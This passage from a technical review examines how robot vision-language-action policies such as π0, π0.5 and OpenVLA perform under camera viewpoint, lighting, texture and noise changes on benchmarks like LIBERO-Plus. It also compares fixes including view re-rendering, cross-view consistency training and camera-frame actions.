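Tests on small agents suggest that the size of the camera movement matters a great deal. *VIGOR* describes an agent that plans with a learned model of its world. A dynamics model predicts the encoder's next features from the current ones and an action, and a planner compares action sequences by predicting three steps ahead. An unfamiliar image does extra damage here, because the dynamics model takes its own faulty predictions as input for the next step. Training therefore has to protect the predictions as well as the encoder:

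1. Shift every image in a batch by up to four pixels, and blend half of them with unrelated pictures.
2. From the features of these images, predict the features of the images that follow, one step at a time.
3. Penalise the squared distance between each prediction and the actual features of the later image, which has only the small shift.
4. Penalise differences between the features of the blended and unblended versions of the same image.

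The researchers trained this agent and eight others with ten seeds each, then tested them with new colours, background videos, altered lights and slightly displaced cameras. On six DeepMind Control Suite tasks, the VIGOR agent averaged 778 points. The next best method averaged 752, and TD-MPC2, the planning agent on which VIGOR builds, averaged 599. On four robot-arm tasks, the corresponding averages were 132, 92 and 40. The blended images alone do not explain the gain. On two tasks from each group, removing the two penalties but keeping the blending lowered the score by 24 per cent on the control tasks and 67 per cent on the arm tasks. Except with background videos, VIGOR came first or nearly first under every kind of change, including displaced cameras.

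Those displacements were small, at most 8 centimetres along each axis at the easy level and 15 at the hard level. In the cart-pole picture described earlier, 15 centimetres corresponds to less than 4 pixels, which is within the range of the shifts used in training. The cart and pole also stay at about the same distance from the camera, so parallax hardly affects them.

In a separate test, *VIGOR* changes the camera's two orbit angles and its roll by up to 27 degrees at the easy level and 72 at the hard level. It also changes the camera's distance, and in one version the camera keeps drifting during the episode. Scores fell sharply for all nine methods, and none kept reliable control. In the cart-pole task, the agent sometimes left the picture entirely, so the policy couldn't see the pole it had to balance.

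The orbits tested here were much larger than the offsets, and an orbit is itself partly a translation. The results therefore don't require the researchers' explanation that the failure comes from a fundamental difference between camera rotation and translation. Testing orbits of two or three degrees would show whether the type of movement matters when the sizes are similar.

### What LIBERO-Plus changes, and what fails

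Researchers have examined large pretrained policies in more detail. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and many vision-language-action models complete more than 90 per cent of them. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered these tasks along seven axes to produce a benchmark of 10,030.

| Axis | What changes |
|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Distance, from 1.01 to 2 times the original; position on a sphere around the scene, within cones of 15 to 75 degrees; orientation, by 2 to 10 degrees |
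| Lighting | Colour, direction, strength of highlights, shadows on or off |
| Background textures | Walls and surroundings, drawn from 950 textures; the surface of the table or floor |
| Sensor noise | Distortions of the image such as jitter and Gaussian blur |
| Object layout | Extra objects of up to 416 kinds; a new position or angle for the target |
| Robot's starting state | The initial angles of the arm's joints |
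| Instruction | Wording, rewritten by a language model |

The first four axes are the only ones that change just the image. The camera axis includes some changes that produce parallax and some that don't, because the orientation tests rotate the camera without moving it.

Fei and colleagues first tested ten models on changes like these. The table gives each model's percentage success rate on the four image axes, with averages calculated from the published figures.

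| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Lighting | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 97.6 | 57.9 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
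| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 |
| Average | 90.6 | 28.5 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 50.8 |

All ten models did worse with a moved camera than under any of the other three changes. Many models tolerate lighting changes, but far from all do, and OpenVLA scored only 4.4 per cent under them. Only changes to the robot's starting state were as damaging as moving the camera, with success averaging 30.5 per cent. Grooten and Vanschoren attribute the benchmark's steepest falls, from 95 to below 30 per cent, to lighting or background changes, but Fei and colleagues attribute them to the camera and the starting state.

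The camera changes may be more severe than the lighting changes, and there is no common unit for comparing them. However, other studies show that even modest camera movements can sharply reduce success rates. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a π0 model trained from a single viewpoint succeeded about 65 per cent of the time from that viewpoint and 6 per cent after a 15-degree orbit. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that moving a wrist camera by 3 centimetres could halve a model's success rate.

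LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, but some models also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist. Part of their apparent robustness may therefore come from the unchanged wrist view. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external view with a black image, three models that still received the wrist view succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of tasks. With both views black, success was almost zero.

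When the outside cameras were moved, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 43 percentage points lower without its wrist camera than with it. Under new lighting, it was 18 points lower. The version with only the outside view was still more sensitive to camera movement than to lighting, keeping 18 per cent of its normal success rate with a moved camera and 72 per cent under new lighting.

Fei and colleagues also applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials each. Let s₀₀ be the success rate without changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates under each change alone, and s₁₁ the rate under both. Their measure of interaction, a covariance calculated among successful trials, simplifies to

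Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)².

It is zero when the two losses multiply as independent losses would. The measured values were consistently negative, so combined changes did more harm than expected from the separate tests. Stone and colleagues had found the same in much smaller agents.

### A π0.5 profile, and the problem of noise

Grooten and Vanschoren tested the four image axes on models that had learned ten LIBERO tasks from demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning. Another version of π0.5 did far better in *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026).

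| Model | Unaltered | Textures | Lighting | Camera | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Grooten and Vanschoren | 78.8 | 89.2 | 83.6 | 17.0 | 12.8 |
| GR00T N1.5, Grooten and Vanschoren | 42.0 | 41.2 | 31.5 | 14.6 | 23.4 |
| π0.5, *Geometric Action Model* | 96.9 | 95.2 | 96.1 | 72.0 | 86.7 |

(The first model's scores with new textures and lighting exceed its score on the unaltered tasks, probably because the test sets contain the ten tasks in different proportions.)

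The first row shows the expected pattern clearly, but the third shows that it isn't inherent to π0.5. The two versions of the model differ by 12.5 points under new lighting and by 55 with a moved camera. π0 varies in the same way. With moved cameras in the final LIBERO-Plus benchmark, Fei and colleagues report 13.8 per cent for π0, while *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* lists 61.0. Fine-tuning evidently strongly affects how well a model tolerates camera movement. Both versions of π0.5 still score well below their lighting results when the camera is moved.

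A photometric change can harm a policy as much as a geometric one. Sensor noise moves nothing in the image, yet the π0.5 model in the first row did even worse with noise than with a moved camera. A model that does badly with a moved camera may still tolerate noise. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, π0 succeeded 79.4 per cent of the time with noise and 15.8 per cent with a moved camera. UniVLA was weak on both, at 25.3 and 4.3 per cent, although it coped well with new textures.

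A likely reason is the loss of fine spatial detail described earlier. A gripper needs that detail to close on a handle a centimetre or two wide, and a new light or tabletop usually leaves the outlines of objects sharp. The noise axis combines several distortions, so scoring blur and random pixel noise separately, and recording whether the arm reaches for the wrong place or grasps imprecisely, would show whether lost detail is the cause.

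### Why a new light matters less than a new viewpoint

The variety of the pretraining photographs can't by itself explain why these models tolerate changes in lighting but not in camera viewpoint, because the photographs vary widely in both. Pretraining probably helps with lighting, but it isn't sufficient, since OpenVLA builds on a pretrained vision-language model and still failed under new lights.

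A better explanation is that most of these models express an action as a movement in the robot's own coordinates, such as "10 centimetres along the base's y-axis". To choose that movement from an image, the network needs the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot, which Li and colleagues point out are missing from the input. If the camera never moves during fine-tuning, the network can learn one fixed relation between camera and robot. That relation still holds when the light changes. It becomes wrong when the camera moves, so the model can reach in the wrong direction even if it recognises a cup from any side.

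Suppose the gripper is 10 centimetres from the cup and the camera orbits the table by 15 degrees. A policy that still uses the old relation will aim 15 degrees to one side and end up 2.6 centimetres from the cup (2 × 10 × sin 7.5°). This is consistent with Heo and colleagues' observations on a real robot, where a policy with a displaced camera moved the gripper close to the object but failed to grasp it precisely.

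However, a policy that keeps taking new images as it moves can correct a wrong direction, so the wrong direction cannot be the whole problem. After a miss of 2.6 centimetres, the next attempt would miss by only 0.7 centimetres. Policies that carry out many actions between images have fewer chances to correct themselves. Some policies also seem to have memorised where objects usually are. Fei and colleagues found that several models were unaffected by extra objects on the table but failed when the target itself was in a new position. For such a policy, moving the camera puts every object in an unusual place in the image.

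### Restoring the old viewpoint

One way to handle a changed camera viewpoint is to convert the new images to the viewpoint the policy was trained on. Heo and colleagues do this by placing a view-synthesis network in front of the unchanged policy. The network takes the current images and the positions of the current and training cameras, and renders the scene as it would appear from the training cameras. Rendering two views takes about 37 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a policy that acts ten times a second.

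In one experiment, LIBERO's outside camera was moved by up to 15 centimetres and 60 degrees while the wrist camera stayed in place. Averaged over three sizes of movement, π0.5 succeeded 69.9 per cent of the time without re-rendering, 94.5 per cent with it, and 87.2 per cent when fine-tuned on extra viewpoints instead. For the smallest movements, fine-tuning lowered success from 92.4 to 87.6 per cent, while re-rendering raised it to 96.4 per cent.

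A comparison of correction methods on LIBERO's longest tasks shows why depth matters. Without correction, π0.5 succeeded 49.0 per cent of the time. A flat warp, which treats the whole scene as if it lay on the tabletop, lowered this to 31.7 per cent. Like the road warp used for driving, it distorts anything upright, including the objects and the gripper. Projecting each pixel to its new position using its true depth raised success to 81.1 per cent, and the view-synthesis network raised it to 88.6 per cent.

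The method needs the camera's position, which someone must measure or software must estimate from markers. The redrawn image becomes unreliable when large parts of the scene are hidden or when the only available camera is far from the old viewpoint.

### Training for the same action from different views

A policy can also learn that different views of the same situation call for the same action. For *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reset a simulator to moments from recorded demonstrations and rendered each moment from the usual camera and from a displaced one. This produced 338,575 image pairs, each with a single correct action.

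Their base model, π0.5, produces actions by starting from random numbers and moving them step by step towards an action, at velocities that the network predicts. If u is the correct velocity, and v₀ and vₚ are the predictions from the usual and displaced cameras, the loss is

L = ½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖vₚ − u‖²) + λ‖vₚ − v₀‖².

The last term looks redundant, since both predictions already have the same target. Its effect becomes clear after splitting the error into two parts, the error of the average prediction v̄ and half the difference between the predictions, δ:

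½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖vₚ − u‖²) = ‖v̄ − u‖² + ‖δ‖².

The extra term raises only the weight on δ², to about 2.8 with the published settings. If the target is 1.0 and the predictions are 0.9 and 0.5, their average is off by 0.3 and δ is 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, and the new loss is 0.09 + 0.11 = 0.20. Training with the new loss therefore penalizes the camera-dependent part of the error more heavily.

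The researchers blacked out the wrist camera throughout, so their success rates are not comparable with the usual LIBERO-Plus scores.

| Training | Usual camera | Moved cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Camera data from LIBERO-Plus | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Paired views, no consistency term | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Paired views with consistency term | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| Consistency term applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8 | 25.8 |

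Most of the improvement came from training on varied viewpoints. The consistency term added 7.4 points, and the lowest of the three training runs with it scored 6.2 points above the highest of the three without it. The mismatched pairs show that the views must come from the same moment, because forcing agreement between different situations pulls the policy towards one average action for all of them.

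The training cameras in this experiment came from the same range as the test cameras. When Huang and colleagues withheld parts of that range, the consistency term still helped with unfamiliar distances, horizontal orbits and camera orientations. With an unfamiliar camera height, it worsened results in both training runs, and success with the usual camera also fell. On a real robot with three training cameras, it raised success from 48 to 67 out of 90 trials at new camera positions and made no difference at familiar ones. The method needs data recorded by several synchronised cameras, which most existing robot datasets lack.

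### Acting in the camera's own coordinates

Li and colleagues make the missing camera relation an explicit output. Their model, CamVLA, predicts a movement in the camera's coordinates, such as "5 centimetres to the right in the picture", and separately estimates the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot. A fixed formula then converts the movement. If a point has camera coordinates p_c, its robot coordinates are p_b = Rp_c + τ, where R is the camera's rotation and τ its position. For a movement between two points, τ cancels:

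Δp_b = RΔp_c.

Therefore, only the estimated rotation has to be right, not the estimated position. On the real robot, the position estimate was off by 27 centimetres after a 15-degree orbit, but the rotation estimate was off by only 9.4 degrees. A rotation error of that size displaces a 10-centimetre movement by 1.6 centimetres.

Li and colleagues trained π0 with and without this change on five household tasks filmed from five positions. They then moved three of the cameras around the robot. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

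| Orbit from the training position | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3 | 79.0 | 15.7 |
| 5° | 53.3 | 68.0 | 14.7 |
| 10° | 39.3 | 55.3 | 16.0 |
| 15° | 16.0 | 29.3 | 13.3 |

CamVLA's gain over plain π0 is about as large with the cameras in their original positions as with the cameras moved, so much of it reflects better learning of the tasks from five viewpoints. Robustness itself improved less. After a 15-degree camera orbit, CamVLA kept 37 per cent of its original success rate and plain π0 kept 25 per cent.

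In simulation, with training cameras every 15 degrees, CamVLA succeeded 51.4 per cent of the time at the viewpoints in between, compared with 33.2 per cent for π0. Giving CamVLA the true camera pose raised its success rate only to 52.3 per cent. With training cameras every 45 degrees, its success rate fell to 21.2 per cent, or 26.3 per cent with the true pose. Knowing the camera pose is evidently not enough if the image features become unfamiliar.

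### Starting from a network that knows geometry

That finding suggests changing the features. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* builds a policy from a network pretrained to estimate depth and camera position from ordinary images. The early layers of this network encode the camera images. An added network combines the resulting features with the instruction, the robot's state and its past actions to predict the features at the next moment. The remaining layers of the pretrained network turn that prediction into a depth map and the next actions. Training penalises errors in the actions, the predicted features and the depth, so that the policy retains the three-dimensional layout while it learns the task.

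The reported gain on LIBERO-Plus's camera tests is 9.7 percentage points. Competing models include π0.5, which scores 72.0 per cent, and Cosmos-Policy, which builds on a video generator and scores 73.4 per cent.

Geometric features don't guarantee robustness to every camera movement. Heo and colleagues also tested GeoAware-VLA, which replaces a policy's ordinary image encoder with features from a pretrained geometric network. It succeeded 86.1 per cent of the time when the outside camera moved. When the wrist camera moved, it succeeded only 5.2 per cent of the time on LIBERO's longest tasks, compared with 28.6 per cent for π0.5. Heo and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to represent the scene relative to the wrist camera, so moving that camera shifted everything at once, but they didn't test this directly.

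### Whether camera robustness costs appearance robustness

The best evidence that a policy can become more robust to both camera and photometric changes comes from plain training on varied data. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations that they generated with altered scenes. In the final benchmark, success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with moved cameras, from 78.6 to 89.3 per cent with noise, from 92.7 to 94.9 per cent under new lighting and from 91.0 to 93.9 per cent with new textures. Because the training data mixed many kinds of changes, these results don't show how camera variety alone would affect the other scores. The results from shifting the critic's images in GR00T N1.5 are closer to a test of that, and the camera and lighting scores rose together there too.

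The experiments with re-rendering, consistent actions and camera coordinates mainly test camera changes, so any loss of robustness to appearance has to be inferred from how each method works. Re-rendering does not change the policy's weights, but the view-synthesis network is itself sensitive to appearance. Before Heo and colleagues adapted the network to simulated images, it lowered π0.5's success on the longest tasks from 49.0 to 33.2 per cent. They attribute this partly to lighting, textures and materials unlike those in the network's training videos, and partly to an unfamiliar arrangement of cameras. Unusual lighting could therefore degrade the re-rendered image even if it would not have affected the policy directly.

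CamVLA has a similar weakness, since it estimates the camera's rotation from image features that a change in lighting may disturb. The consistency method seems less vulnerable because Huang and colleagues varied the colours of the two views independently during training, which should teach the policy to ignore colour as well as viewpoint. However, they list lighting changes among the conditions they did not test.

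LIBERO-Plus already contains the lighting, texture and noise tests needed to check these predictions. They should be run on each method with the usual camera and again with a moved one. If performance dropped with the usual camera, that would mean the method had made the policy itself more sensitive to appearance. If it dropped only with the moved camera, the more likely cause would be the step that compensates for the movement, such as redrawing the image or estimating the rotation.
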